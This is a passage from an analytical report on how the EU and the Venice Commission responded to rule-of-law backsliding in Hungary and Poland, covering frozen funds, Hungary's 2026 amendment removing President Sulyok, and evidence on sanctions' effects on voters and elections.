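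Nine days later the Commission cleared the way for Poland to receive the whole €137 billion. It accepted that Poland met the Charter condition and had reached the recovery milestones on judicial discipline. It relied on the plan, the 2022 law and steps that Bodnar could take without parliament. The first €6.3 billion in regular recovery payments arrived in April. Poland also joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which needed no new law.

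The plan largely failed because neither Duda nor Nawrocki would sign the main bills. Uitz writes that in May 2026 Tusk's government was still working around presidential vetoes. She adds that the Commission's willingness to accept alternatives to legislation has raised doubts about whether its decisions were legal.

### Whether the EU paid too early

John Morijn and Kim Lane Scheppele, two law professors who have long followed both countries, warned the Commission on 25 May 2026 not to release money to Hungary too early, as they argued it had done with Poland. In an article that Wahl summarises, they said the EU should wait until the new laws have been enacted and the authorities are applying them. Ćapeta had derived much the same rule from EU legislation three months earlier.

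In a February 2024 special report on the rule of law, the European Court of Auditors, which examines how the EU spends its budget, judged that the Conditionality Regulation protected the budget better than earlier rules had, but that risks remained. Political considerations could influence decisions to impose or lift measures, and a state could adopt remedies that looked adequate on paper but did not work in practice. In a 2025 review of the recovery fund, the auditors criticised milestones for measuring how far a state had carried out its plan more than what the plan had achieved. A milestone on judicial independence has this weakness too. The Commission can easily check that parliament has passed a law on judges, but it takes years to see whether judges rule more freely because of it.

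The warning is hard to apply to Poland. Tusk's government wanted the reforms, but the president and the Tribunal, who could block them, belonged to the opposing camp. If the Commission had waited for the laws, Duda could have kept €137 billion from his opponents by refusing to sign. Withholding money could not make the government pass laws that others could block. That was a good reason to release some of the money, but not to clear all of it at once. The recovery fund pays in instalments and cohesion funds reimburse spending over several years, so the Commission could have matched the early payments to what Bodnar could do alone and kept the later ones until parliament had acted. Instead, the EU gave up its main financial leverage before any of the captured institutions had changed.

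The Commission did better with Hungary. It required new laws before it would release money, and the government, which had the votes, passed more than 100. The Commission was less strict about whether anyone was applying them. Parliament passed most of the new rules over the summer, and the Council lifted the suspension six weeks after the summer ended, too soon to see how the authorities would use them. In July the Commission still complained in its own Rule of Law Report that few high-level corruption cases ended in prosecution or a final judgment. The recovery fund had a deadline at the end of August, and Hungary would have lost €10 billion if the Commission had insisted on a longer trial period. The Commission could have waited until December on the €4.2 billion without Hungary losing anything more, but it would not have learned much in two extra months.

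The elections changed the governments' responses more than they changed the EU's demands. Orbán's government set up the Integrity Authority and reformed the judges' council, and the EU released €10.2 billion in return. In Poland, the Law and Justice government closed one chamber of the Supreme Court and received only the money that did not depend on the courts. Magyar's government took one summer to meet nearly all the recovery conditions that Orbán's had left unmet for more than three years, although the EU had offered both governments the same money.

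Some Hungarian money may still depend on laws that Magyar has not changed. The May agreement covered nearly all the frozen funds. Uitz notes that the Charter conditions include repealing the 2021 law on the portrayal of homosexuality.

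## Venice Commission opinions, from Poland in 2016 to Hungary in 2026

After 2011 the Hungarian and Polish governments rejected many of the opinions that the Venice Commission's constitutional lawyers wrote about them, including some they had asked for. In 2026 Tamás Sulyok, the President of Hungary, whom the new majority wanted to remove, asked the Commission for an opinion. By early December he had lost his office and the Commission had not yet issued one.

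### How the lawyers produce an opinion

Several offices in the same state can ask the Venice Commission for an opinion, so a request may come from a government's opponents. Poland's foreign minister asked for one in December 2015, and the speaker of its opposition-led Senate did so in December 2019. Council of Europe bodies can also request an opinion on any member state without its consent.

A few members of the Venice Commission, called rapporteurs, usually draft an opinion and discuss it with the authorities. The plenary, which meets four times a year, then debates and adopts it. The opinion on Hungary's 15th constitutional amendment, which parliament adopted in April 2025, followed this procedure. According to the Venice Commission's notice of the request, the chair of a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked for the opinion on 26 May 2025. A delegation visited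 Budapest on 28 and 29 August and met officials, including some from the justice ministry. The Venice Commission's *Opinions for "Hungary"* records that the plenary adopted the opinion at its meeting on 9 and 10 October, six months after the amendment passed.

Under Article 14a of its rules of procedure, the Venice Commission can issue an urgent opinion between plenaries, and the next plenary can endorse it. On 21 February 2022 it issued an urgent opinion on Belarus's constitution, which the plenary endorsed less than four weeks later.

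Each state names a member and a substitute for renewable four-year terms. Hungary's member in 2026, László Trócsányi, was Orbán's justice minister from 2014 to 2019 and in that job promoted a separate system of administrative courts, which the Venice Commission criticised. The Commission's *Hungary* page listed András Zs. Varga, the president of the Kúria, as the substitute. Orbán's majority had elected him over the judges' objections. Neither could do much for Sulyok, because Hungary's member may not even be in the room when the plenary discusses the case (Barta 2026, *A Velencei Bizottság magyar tagja még az ülésteremben sem lehet ott*). The rule prevents a state from voting on itself, but a government can still appoint a loyal member who votes on other states' cases.

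### Hungary from 2011 to 2013

The Venice Commission took up eleven requests about Hungary in these three years. The government made the first one while drafting the new constitution. In March 2011 the Venice Commission recommended a wide debate and warned against "too rigid time constraints". Parliament adopted the constitution three weeks later with the votes of the governing majority.

Hungary did change some of its laws in response to later opinions. In March 2012 the Venice Commission objected that the president of the National Judicial Office, a single official elected by parliament, had too much power over judges' careers and could move cases from one court to another. That summer parliament transferred some of the president's powers to the judges' council. It let the president keep the power to move cases, and in March 2013 it wrote that power into the constitution through the Fourth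 Amendment.

Two days after the Fourth Amendment passed, both the government and the Secretary General of the Council of Europe asked the Venice Commission for an opinion on it. In its June 2013 opinion, the Venice Commission sharply criticised parliament for using the constitution to protect provisions from the Constitutional Court, in some cases after the court had already struck them down. In September parliament passed a fifth amendment that removed the power to move cases between courts. It also deleted a clause, to which the European Commission had objected, that let the state raise a special tax to pay for court judgments, including those of the Court of Justice. The EU and the Council of Europe were both pressing Hungary at the time, so these changes cannot be credited to the Venice Commission alone.

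| Objection | Hungary's response by the end of 2013 | Later |
|---|---|---|
| One official controls judges' careers | Some powers moved to the judges' council | Stronger council in 2023, when the EU was blocking money |
| The same official can move cases between courts | Abolished | |
| Campaign advertising barred from commercial broadcasters | Allowed, but only free of charge | Still regulated in the constitution in June 2026 |
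| Parliament decides which churches get full recognition | Wording changed, parliament's decision kept | Still in the constitution in June 2026 |
| Constitutional Court cannot review most tax and budget laws | Kept | Repealed in July 2026 |
| Constitutional Court can check only the procedure of constitutional amendments | Kept | Still the rule when Sulyok needed the court in 2026 |

The change on advertising met the objection only formally, because commercial broadcasters had no reason to give away airtime. The powers given to the judges' council were similarly weak in practice. In 2019 the council asked parliament to remove the head of the National Judicial Office, but the governing majority refused.

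Orbán's government gave way most readily on provisions it didn't need. It kept the limits on the Constitutional Court, which protected its legislation. The last limit in the table later hurt the Fidesz-era President, because it left the court unable to judge whether a constitutional amendment could lawfully remove him.

### Poland in 2016 and 2020

The Polish foreign minister, Witold Waszczykowski, asked the Venice Commission for an opinion on a law of 22 December 2015 that changed how the Constitutional Tribunal worked. The law required 13 of the 15 judges to sit in most important cases and a two-thirds majority to strike down legislation. The Tribunal's president was then allowing only 12 judges to hear cases, so the law would have paralysed the court unless he admitted the judges whose seats were in dispute. The law also required the Tribunal to take cases in the order they arrived, which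 would have delayed any ruling on new legislation.

On 9 March 2016 the Tribunal held the law unconstitutional, and the government refused to publish the judgment. Two days later the Venice Commission adopted its opinion. It found that the law would cripple the Tribunal and endanger the rule of law, democracy and human rights, and told the government to publish the judgment. It also criticised the previous parliament for electing judges to seats it did not yet have the right to fill. Waszczykowski had asked for the opinion, but his government rejected its main conclusions. A new law in July restored decisions by simple majority and lowered the quorum to 11, but kept other ways to delay cases. When the Venice Commission prepared a second opinion in October, the government refused to take part in the session.

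The European Commission used the opinion. It had started a formal dialogue with Poland in January 2016 and needed an outside judgment on a law that it had no clear power to challenge in court. In July 2016 it recommended that Poland publish the Tribunal's rulings and take the Venice Commission's opinion fully into account in any reform. Poland refused. When the European Commission proposed the Article 7 procedure in December 2017, it again relied on the Venice Commission's opinions, both on the Tribunal and on the later court laws. By then Law and Justice had taken control of the Tribunal despite the opinion.

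In 2019 the Polish government did not want an opinion on the disciplinary bill for judges known as the muzzle law. The lower house had passed the bill, and the opposition-controlled Senate could delay it but not stop it. The Senate's speaker, Tomasz Grodzki, asked the Venice Commission for an urgent opinion on 30 December. Rapporteurs visited Warsaw on 9 and 10 January 2020, and the opinion appeared on 16 January, 17 days after the request. The Commission and the Council of Europe's human rights directorate, writing jointly, warned that judges could face punishment for rulings that European law required, and advised parliament not to adopt the bill.

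The Senate rejected the bill the next day, the lower house overrode it within a week, and the President signed it in February. The Court of Justice condemned the central provisions in June 2023, almost three and a half years after the Venice Commission had. The Strasbourg court also quoted the Venice Commission's Polish opinions in its judgments on the National Council of the Judiciary. The main advantage of an urgent opinion is probably its speed, since it can put the legal objections on record while parliament is still voting, although a government with a majority can ignore them.

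### Hungary's 17th amendment

Magyar had called on Sulyok and other senior Orbán-era officials to resign, and Sulyok refused. On 22 June 2026 the government published a draft constitutional amendment, and parliament adopted it on 13 July. The amendment ended Sulyok's term as President on the day after it took effect, more than two and a half years early. His successor would serve until a new constitution enters into force, but for no longer than five years.

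The amendment restored the age limit of 70 that had applied to Constitutional Court judges until 2012. The limit applies to sitting judges too, so four of the 15, including the court's president, lost their seats on 1 September. The amendment also barred anyone who has served 12 years in parliament from standing again, and created an authority to recover state assets. The presidents of the Kúria and the National Judicial Office kept their posts, but judges gained the right to propose recalling them.

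Sulyok had written to the Venice Commission on 29 May, before there was a draft. In *Question (and sub-questions) addressed to the European Commission for Democracy through Law* (the Venice Commission's official name), Sulyok (2026) argued that a Hungarian president can be held responsible for breaking the law but not for his politics. The constitution already had a removal procedure, in which two thirds of parliament can bring charges and the Constitutional Court decides whether the President broke the law intentionally. According to Sulyok, Magyar's reasons were that voters wanted a change of system and that the President was unworthy and unpopular, and none of these was a ground for removal. He added that a two-thirds requirement gives no protection when the government itself holds two thirds of the seats.

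He also relied on two judgments against governments that had removed independent officials, Jóri and Rimšēvičs. This was a weak part of his case, because both judgments rested on specific EU rules and no such rule protects a head of state. The Strasbourg court is unlikely to help him either, because it held in *Paksas v. Lithuania* (2011) that the right to a fair hearing did not cover the impeachment of a president.

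His best argument concerned his own election. Parliament had elected him under rules that had barely changed since 1990, and no European body had objected to them. That distinguishes him from Varga, for whom parliament changed the eligibility rules, and from the Polish judges whose appointments the European courts found irregular.

In June, Sulyok also asked the Constitutional Court whether an amendment could end an official's term. Seven of the 15 judges asked to be excused because of a conflict of interest, and the court's president took the case off the agenda.

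### Objections from Hungarian rights groups

The groups that had opposed Orbán's changes to the courts disagreed about whether parliament could remove Sulyok this way. Amnesty International Hungary thought the removal might have merit but had to go through impeachment, according to Logos Press' *Hungary returns to EU rule of law controversy over constitutional reform*. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union objected to rushing such large changes through without broad debate.

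The Hungarian Helsinki Committee accepted the removal itself, because impeachment would have gone to judges chosen by the previous majority, with no deadline for a decision. The court could not handle Sulyok's question in June, which suggests the concern was reasonable. But the Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) criticised almost everything about how the government carried out the removal. The public had five days to comment, when the law required at least eight. The official explanation for removing the head of state was a "serious loss of public trust", with no account of what he had done wrong. For the judges, the explanation only restated the text.

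The organisation had two main complaints about the age limit. The government applied it to sitting judges immediately, and it removed people for being 70 when the real objection was to how the previous majority had chosen them. The organisation wanted parliament to end the terms of every judge whom Fidesz had elected without meaningful opposition support, because that criterion matched the reason for intervening. Its conditions were that the opposition gain a real say in choosing the successors and that the removed judges could stand again. This would have removed more judges but been harder to dismiss as a pretext. The government's version disrupts the court less and lets it keep working. It also gives the governing majority four seats to fill immediately.

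The Helsinki Committee also objected to making the removal of the heads of the courts depend on the judges. Under the plan Magyar outlined, parliament could vote on a recall only if two thirds of the judges supported it, and the recall would then need two thirds in parliament too. Judges who had been under pressure for years might be afraid to vote, and a president whom a majority opposed could still survive. Three of the organisation's lawyers, writing after the vote in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments* (Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek, 2026), thought this might deepen the crisis in the courts. They preferred removing Varga directly once parliament had elected a successor under new rules.

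The 12-year limit on serving in parliament had nothing to do with repairing the courts, and it will affect the opposition first, since Fidesz has many long-serving members and Tisza is new. The Helsinki Committee doubted that the limit would survive a challenge at the European Court of Human Rights. The *Paksas* judgment supports that doubt, because the court found a permanent ban on sitting in parliament disproportionate even for a president removed for gross breaches of the constitution.

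### The case for an exception

Nóra Chronowski, a constitutional lawyer, defends President Sulyok's removal in Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026). She argues that he had not stood above party politics and guarded the constitution, as the President is supposed to do. In 2025 he signed the 15th amendment without comment, although it let a minister suspend the citizenship of dual nationals with no legal remedy and prepared the ground for banning Pride marches. He turned to the Constitutional Court and the Venice Commission only when his own post was at stake. In her view this makes his removal acceptable as an exceptional, temporary step towards a new constitution.

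Chronowski also argues that the clause was not legislation against one person, because Sulyok could have been nominated again and the rules for electing a president stayed the same. This is unconvincing, since the party that had just removed him controlled the nomination in practice. The Helsinki Committee, which also supported the removal, called the clause tailor-made. Chronowski points out that the constitution still contains the clauses that ended Baka's and Jóri's terms. She distinguishes them by their purpose, because those removals weakened the rule of law and this one is meant to restore it. But Orbán's government also said in 2011 that it was building a better constitutional order, so purpose can justify an exception only if somebody other than the majority checks it.

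The Venice Commission had already considered this problem in Poland, where the Tusk government wanted to undo irregular appointments. In a 2024 opinion, it accepted that people appointed unconstitutionally cannot claim the usual protection of their term. According to the Helsinki Committee, it went further in March 2026, saying that irremovability is a means of protecting the rule of law and may give way when the two conflict. It required clear and public reasons, broad consultation beforehand, no disproportionate harm to the people affected, and an independent procedure for choosing their successors.

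Hungary's amendment largely fails these conditions. The government gave hardly any official reasons, and five days was too short for broad consultation. Parliament chose the next President, Baka, under the ordinary rules, which let one party decide alone. The 2024 reasoning does not support the government's position on Sulyok, because nobody has found his election irregular. It might support the government's position on some of the Constitutional Court judges, but the age limit applied regardless of how they had been appointed.

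### Waiting for the Venice Commission

In early June Sulyok announced that the Venice Commission was treating his request as urgent. The Commission's president, Marta Cartabia, and its Austrian member, Christoph Grabenwarter, came to Budapest on 2 July at Magyar's invitation. They met Sulyok, Magyar and several ministers. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission President concludes visit to Hungary* (2026) records that the talks covered the timing of the amendment's adoption. Magyar said afterwards that the delegation had voiced no criticism of the plan to remove Sulyok, according to Telex's *Venice Commission delegation voiced no criticism of constitutional amendment to remove President*. Neither account shows that the visitors approved of the plan, and they were unlikely to announce a verdict before the opinion was written.

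Parliament voted eleven days later. On the same day, Sulyok's office said that the Venice Commission had switched to its ordinary procedure and would take up the matter in October (Népszava's *A Velencei Bizottság a korábban jelzett sürgős helyett csak rendes eljárási menetben* (2026)). According to Sereg's *Nemcsak Sulyok Tamás, hanem a Tisza-kormány kérdéseire is válaszol a Velencei Bizottság* (2026), the Hungarian government then added questions about the future constitution, and the date moved to the plenary of 11 and 12 December. The Commission's *Ongoing opinion requests* still lists the combined opinion as pending.

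Fidesz now advocates the Venice Commission's standards. On 29 October its MPs gave a visiting delegation a legal analysis arguing that the amendment breached European standards by ending the terms of the President and, by their count, five judges. Gondola's *A Velencei Bizottság vizsgálja a Tisza-kormány joggyakorlatát* (2026) lists Gergely Gulyás, who helped to table the 2011 proposals that ended Baka's term, among those at the meeting. Eörsi (2026), in *Sulyok a Velencei Bizottságnál is rossz helyen keresi vélt igazát*, replies that the party ignored the Commission's opinions while it governed, though Fidesz's record does not make its argument about the judges wrong.

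### Whether the standards stayed the same

The Venice Commission was slower with Hungary in 2026 than with Poland in 2020. It produced the Polish opinion in 17 days, and 21 days passed between the Hungarian draft and the vote. By the day of the vote, it had been holding Sulyok's first request for more than six weeks and had sent its president to Budapest. The delay may have innocent explanations, since the Hungarian amendment covered many more subjects and an urgent opinion could no longer influence it after the vote. But the Commission also handled an urgent request in 2026 on Serbian judicial laws that parliament had adopted months earlier, as Agence Europe's *Council of Europe’s Venice Commission criticises reform of judicial system in Serbia* (2026) reports. It could at least have published a short opinion on the Hungarian President and the judges and left the rest for later.

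The December text will show whether the Venice Commission also applied a softer standard. Its relevant precedents include the Polish opinions and its work on Montenegro, where it examined how an age limit could end Constitutional Court judges' terms early. If the Commission accepts the Hungarian age limit, it will have to explain why Hungary did not need to provide the reasons and consultation it asked of Poland.

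The EU had less law to apply to Sulyok's case, and the European Commission had not sued over Baka's either. The case of the four Constitutional Court judges is harder. The European Commission had sued Poland over the retirement age of its Supreme Court judges, and the Court of Justice ruled that Poland had not justified applying the new limit to judges already in office. Poland's change was harsher, because it reached more judges at a younger age and let the President decide who could stay, and Hungary was restoring an old rule. But the legal question is similar, and the European Commission does not seem to have raised it formally.

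In the same months, the European Commission was releasing Hungary's frozen money, which required bills that Sulyok could have delayed. The Commission therefore stood to gain from his departure, whatever its lawyers thought of the method. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, accuses Magyar of giving up sovereignty to please Brussels, but also notes that his constitutional changes went beyond what the EU had demanded. That makes it harder to blame the EU for the removals, but the EU can still be blamed for its silence about them.

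The December opinion cannot return Sulyok to office, and the four judges have already left. It may matter more for the new constitution, about which Magyar's government has asked three questions. Tisza has the votes to adopt that text alone, as Fidesz did in 2011, but it has promised broad consultation and a referendum. This time the advice should arrive before there is a draft to vote on.

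## What worked, how fast and at whose expense across the cases

A change of government did not return anyone to the post they had lost in any of the seven cases. The few judges and regulators who went back did so earlier, most of them while the government that had moved against them was still in power. Institutions recovered later, if at all, and mainly in Hungary after the April 2026 election. Times in the table are counted from the government's act, except in the rows on Article 7 and frozen money, where they are counted from the EU's first formal step.

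| Case | Restored? | Institution recovered? | Time taken | Who paid | Before or after a change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief judge Baka, Hungary | No | No; in April 2026 no court could yet review such a removal | 4½ years to the final judgment | Hungarian treasury (€100,000) and Baka | Judgment before, compliance outstanding at the change |
| Data protection commissioner Jóri, Hungary | No | Partly; his successor got firmer protection | 2¼ years to the judgment | Hungarian treasury and Jóri | Before |
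| Central bank governor Rimšēvičs, Latvia | Yes | Never captured | 1 year | No fine | No change needed |
| Klubrádió's licence, Hungary | No | No | 5 years to the judgment | The station and its listeners | Judgment before, compliance left to the new government |
| Supreme Court retirement age, Poland | Yes | Yes, on this point | 3½ months | No fine | Before |
| Disciplinary chamber, Poland | Some suspended judges | Partly; chamber closed, much of the system kept | 4½ years to closure | Polish treasury (€556.5 million) | Before |
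| Constitutional Tribunal, Poland | No | No; two rival leaderships in late 2026 | 10 years to the Court of Justice's judgment | People with cases before it | Judgment after, dispute unresolved |
| Article 7, Poland and Hungary | No | No | Poland 6½ years to closure; Hungary open after 8 | Nobody directly | Polish case closed after; Hungarian case still open |
| Frozen money, Hungary and Poland | No | Partly before the elections; much more in Hungary in 2026 | Hungary 13 months to a first court reform, 4½ years to the end of the suspension | Towns, universities and companies; Hungary lost €2.1 billion for good | Some changes before, most after |
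| Venice Commission opinions | No | Minor changes in Hungary in 2012 and 2013 | 17 days for the fastest opinion | Nobody | Before |

Nobody who returned had been out for much more than two years. The longer cases ended in compensation or a declaration that the state had broken the law.

Public budgets bore most of the cost. None of the €556.5 million that Poland lost went to the judges whom the disciplinary chamber had punished, whereas Baka and Jóri received some compensation from the state that removed them.

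### Why some officeholders came back

The clearest difference between the judges and officials who returned to their posts and those who did not is whether someone else already held the post. In Latvia, the vice-governor was only standing in for Rimšēvičs. Poland had not yet filled all the places of its retired Supreme Court judges, and a suspended judge such as Tuleya still had a post to return to. But Baka's and Jóri's successors were in office before either case reached a European court. Law and Justice filled the disputed seats on the Polish Constitutional Tribunal within days of winning power, and the first European judgment about them came more than five years later.

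In 2012, a single Hungarian law forced judges into early retirement, and the same rulings condemned it. Ordinary judges could rejoin a court that had since hired others. Former court presidents generally could not get that position back, because a court has only one president. The government, the legal defeat and the delay were the same for both groups, so they don't explain the difference.

Latvia's case suggests that it also helps if the remedy takes effect by itself, but this is harder to establish. The Court of Justice has annulled a national removal only once, and Latvia had not captured its central bank. If the court had annulled Jóri's removal, two commissioners would have had a claim to the same office, and somebody in Hungary would still have had to choose between them. A self-executing remedy is also not always necessary, since Poland obeyed an interim order in 2018 that needed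 its cooperation. In 2021, when the disciplinary chamber had been operating for about three years, Poland defied the same sort of order from the same court.

Timing may not be the whole explanation either. A government that fills a post at once probably wants control of it more, and might have defied an early order too. Hungary's parliament elected Baka's successor before his term had ended, which gives little reason to think that a letter from Brussels in December 2011 would have stopped it.

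The Commission can at least control how soon it sues. It took Poland to court three months after the Supreme Court judges had to leave, but more than a year after the muzzle law took effect.

### A Commission that needs the governments it polices

The Commission and the Court of Justice can act without the vote of governments that Article 7 requires, and they produced nearly all the results in the table. But the Commission decides when to act, and its decisions depend partly on governments.

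Kelemen and Pavone (2022) studied this dependence across all of EU law in *Where Have the Guardians Gone?*, counting infringement cases from 1978 to 2019. The number of cases the Commission opened rose from 95 in 1978 to 1,952 in 2004, then fell 67% by 2018. Referrals to the Court of Justice fell 87% over the same 14 years, although the EU had gained many new members.

Several innocent explanations fit the figures badly. Complaints to the Commission reached record levels, but they should have fallen if governments had started obeying EU law. The Commission won about 90% of its cases both before and after 2004, but its success rate should have risen if it had dropped weak cases to concentrate on strong ones. The court also did not assign the remaining cases to larger panels of judges, which it tends to do with important cases.

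Kelemen and Pavone's explanation is that the Commission went easy on governments to win their support for its legislation. They interviewed 24 people, 17 of them Commission insiders. Several recalled prime ministers haranguing José Manuel Barroso, the Commission's president from 2004, about cases he had never heard of. One said he took a wheeled case full of infringement briefings to summits. From 2008 to 2016, Commission departments had to hold a confidential dialogue with the government, called EU Pilot, before opening most cases. The career officials who ran the cases had overwhelmingly opposed this. When the requirement ended, case numbers only partly recovered.

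The fall in the number of cases is well documented, but the evidence for the motive is mostly anonymous recollections, some from officials who had lost the internal argument. *The Watchdog is Still Watching* (Condinanzi, Alberti and Burelli, 2022), a reply to an earlier article by the same two scholars, questions whether the Commission has loosened its control at all, and whether its mix of political and technical roles is the system's main flaw. Condinanzi coordinated a national office for resolving infringement proceedings, so he knew the process from the side of the governments that the Commission sues. Most infringement cases also have nothing to do with judges. On the rule of law specifically, *Treaties Without a Guardian* (Scheppele, 2023) calls the Commission's record "spotty at best".

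The theory would explain the timing of the €10.2 billion release to Hungary, though nobody has proved that motive. It fits Poland less well. Kelemen and Pavone expect the Commission to treat all governments alike to avoid looking partisan. But Maurice reports that von der Leyen, who belongs to the same European party as Tusk, had indicated before the Polish election that she intended to release the money.

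Governments' tolerance also has limits. *Sanctioning democratic backsliding in the European Union* attributes the EU's move from inaction to material sanctions in 2021 to two processes. Voters in other countries came to care about the issue, which gave mainstream parties there an electoral reason to support sanctions, and governments became readier to act once the offenders disrupted cooperation between member states. Article 7 followed a similar course. According to EPC (2025), a paper from the European Policy Centre, the European Parliament considered moving to the stage before sanctions in 2024, when Hungary was blocking EU support for Ukraine, and then dropped the idea. A government that captures its courts but causes no trouble in the Council may therefore face no response for a long time.

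### Money against control

The EU could withhold far more money than the court had ever imposed in fines. Mortera-Martinez and Tordoir (2023), in *Hungary, Poland and the rule of law*, put the EU's annual cohesion and recovery money at 4.3% of 2022 GDP for Hungary and 3% for Poland. For Hungary, that is roughly €7 billion a year, about twenty times what a €1 million daily fine adds up to over a year.

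Sums of that size did get laws passed. In early 2023 the Centre for European Reform (CER), a think tank, observed that Orbán had rushed anti-corruption reforms through parliament, and that the Polish lower house had passed a law on 13 January undoing some of the judicial changes. It thought the EU had partly succeeded but was still far from its goal. The Polish law also divided the governing coalition. Law and Justice, the main governing party, needed the money before an election, but the small party of the justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, opposed the law. Ziobro had built the system it would have weakened, so the money mattered less to him.

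Academic studies have also found mixed results. Sedelmeier, in *Anchoring Democracy from Above?*, compared the EU's responses to Hungary and Romania in 2012 and 2013, and found that the effects of social pressure, infringement cases and linking one issue to another varied by issue and country. Holesch and Portela (2025), in *Money Talks?*, applied research on international sanctions to the EU's later conflicts with Hungary and Poland. They expected measures to work better when the threat was credible and the economic cost high, and concluded that infringement cases and frozen funds were only partially effective. They describe Article 7 as already shown to be ineffective.

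The claim that governments gave way when the money exceeded the value of control is testable only if one predicts in advance what a ruling party will protect. Otherwise that value can be measured only by what governments refuse to give up, which makes the claim true by definition. A party that fears losing an election should hold on longest to appointments that outlast its time in office, and both governments did. Orbán's majority changed how parliament would choose the next president of the Kúria but kept the sitting one, whose nine-year term ran beyond the 2026 election. Law and Justice closed the disciplinary chamber but kept the council that selects judges, who serve for life.

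Hungary's asylum fine shows that a government may value things other than control of institutions. Two successive governments have let the fine accumulate, probably because they feared voters' reaction more than the fine.

### How voters react to EU sanctions

The EU has also held back for fear of how voters would react. Some scholars have warned that outside pressure makes people rally behind their government. *Enforcement and public opinion* (Toshkov, Mazepus and colleagues, 2025) says that the Commission waited until after Hungary's 2022 election to open its case on EU funds, to avoid accusations of meddling.

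Toshkov and colleagues tested Polish opinion in July 2022, when Poland was still being fined €1 million a day. They gave 1,200 people a short account of the disciplinary chamber and the fine. A control group read only that, while five other groups each also read one argument: that sanctions might push Poland out of the EU, that the procedure was fair, that it was unfair, that the EU might later use sanctions over other issues, or that most Poles value independent courts. Everyone then answered four questions, such as whether the sanctions were justified and whether Poland should pay. The researchers averaged the answers on a seven-point scale.

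The control group averaged 4.4, slightly in favour of the sanctions. Only the argument about other Poles' views seemed to make a difference. It raised the average by 0.29 points, which could easily be chance, and by 0.39 among people who had understood the text, where the evidence is somewhat stronger. The gain came from people already inclined to accept sanctions. Party loyalty mattered more. After the researchers allowed for other attitudes, voters for the pro-EU opposition still scored about a point higher than people who had not voted or had chosen another party, and voters for Law and Justice or the far-right Confederation scored about 0.7 points lower. Only 34% of respondents knew the size of the fine.

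Toshkov and colleagues conclude that sanctions may not provoke a backlash but are unlikely to create public pressure for reform. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. All participants, including the control group, read about the fine, so the experiment compared arguments about sanctions and could not measure how the sanctions themselves affected opinion.

A larger survey addressed that question more directly. For *Enforcing the Rule of Law in the EU*, Stiansen, Naurin and colleagues (2023) questioned 5,007 Poles in June 2023, four months before Law and Justice lost its majority. One group read a neutral description of the chamber, another read that Polish judges and lawyers had criticised it, a third read about the fines and the blocked money, and a fourth read about the EU's measures together with the government's defence. Reading about the EU's actions neither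 turned people against the changes to the courts nor rallied them behind the government.

Three days after the survey began, the Commission happened to open a case against a new Polish law, which allowed a second test. The law was on investigating Russian influence, and many people thought it was aimed at Tusk. People who answered after the news rated Polish and EU politicians about the same as people who answered before it.

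Stiansen and colleagues caution that these results don't prove enforcement has no effect on opinion. Many respondents paid little attention to the texts, and most already knew about the dispute. People who saw the EU as a critic of the changes were also somewhat more likely to oppose them, but they may have opposed the changes first. The evidence from Hungary is thinner. Stiansen and colleagues cite an experiment by Cheruvu and Krehbiel in which Hungarians split evenly over a judgment allowing the EU to withhold money from Hungary, and few wanted to leave the court's jurisdiction. This evidence suggests that the EU has been too afraid of a backlash and gained little from its delay in 2022.

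### Did outside pressure help to change the governments?

Most recovery followed an election, which makes it hard to say what European pressure achieved. The pressure may have had little effect on who won, it may have helped the opposition win, or it may have kept enough judges, journalists and organisations independent for an election to change something.

The Hungarian polls mostly suggest that pressure had little effect. In January 2026 the pollster Medián (2026) asked 1,000 people to explain their party choice in their own words. Among those who had chosen a party, 17% wanted a change of government and 16% spoke of hope for change. In another Medián poll after the election, 49% of respondents blamed corruption for Fidesz's defeat and 19% blamed falling living standards, according to Daily News Hungary's *Why Orbán lost*. *Magyar's mandate* (2026), from the think tank the European Council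 on Foreign Relations, reports a poll of 1,001 people in which only 15% of respondents, and 21% of Tisza voters, put relations with the EU among the country's two most important issues.

Those answers do not rule out an indirect effect. *Hungary vote driven by domestic anger but opens door to EU reset* (Nuttall, 2026) reports that Paweł Zerka, one of the think tank's analysts, said few people had voted on European issues, but that voters may have wanted a normal European country that was less corrupt and benefited from EU funds. Corruption was also the EU's main complaint when it suspended Hungary's money. The freeze also let Magyar's opposition party, Tisza, promise money that Orbán had failed to get. CER (2026) describes unlocking about €17 billion as Tisza's central economic pitch.

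The freeze may also have hurt the government through the economy. Eurac Research's *A revolution at the ballot box?* says the freeze hit Hungary hard, and RTÉ dates the country's stagnation from 2022, when EU money slowed. But prices were also rising sharply, with inflation peaking at 24.6% in 2023, according to European Leadership Network's *Understanding Hungary’s political earthquake and the rise of Péter Magyar*. OSW, the Centre for Eastern Studies in Warsaw, reports that economic confidence fell after 2022 and then partly recovered. Most of the money stayed blocked throughout, so the freeze alone cannot explain both the fall and the recovery.

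Orbán won three elections as the incumbent after taking office in 2010, and Law and Justice won one after taking office in 2015. Both then lost the first parliamentary election after the EU began to withhold large sums. The withheld money may have contributed, but these are only two elections, and voters in both countries were worried about the economy for other reasons. Social Europe's *Orbán’s propaganda machine lost because Fidesz believed its own story* points out that stagnation and corruption were not new, and that Fidesz had successfully blamed Brussels and others for them in 2014, 2018 and 2022. It gives more weight to the arrival of Magyar, a former insider who appealed to disillusioned Fidesz voters as well as Orbán's old opponents. The EU had no part in his break with the party in 2024.

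The evidence that European pressure kept institutions alive is stronger for Poland than for Hungary. Maurice cites research that credits EU procedures and support for civil society with sustaining resistance under Law and Justice. The Supreme Court judges who returned in 2018 are the most concrete example. In Hungary, courts still ruled against the president of the Kúria in 2025, but nobody has shown that European pressure made this possible. Tisza also won its majority while people chosen by Fidesz still controlled the media regulator, the public broadcaster and the Constitutional Court.

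What the new governments changed after the two elections depended more on their seats in parliament than on EU pressure. The EU released money to both, but only Magyar's government had the votes to change the constitution. His government also took steps that the EU had not required. According to OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office*, it limited prime ministers to eight years, which bars Orbán from returning to the post, and replaced the management of the public media.

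### Evidence that could settle the question

Researchers could use election results by town to test whether the freeze helped the opposition. Some places lost more EU money than others, and among universities, only those run by public interest trusts lost access to new grants. If Tisza gained more in the places that lost most, after allowing for how they had voted before, the freeze probably reduced Fidesz's vote. The comparison could be biased, because the Hungarian government influenced where EU money went and may have protected its own strongholds.

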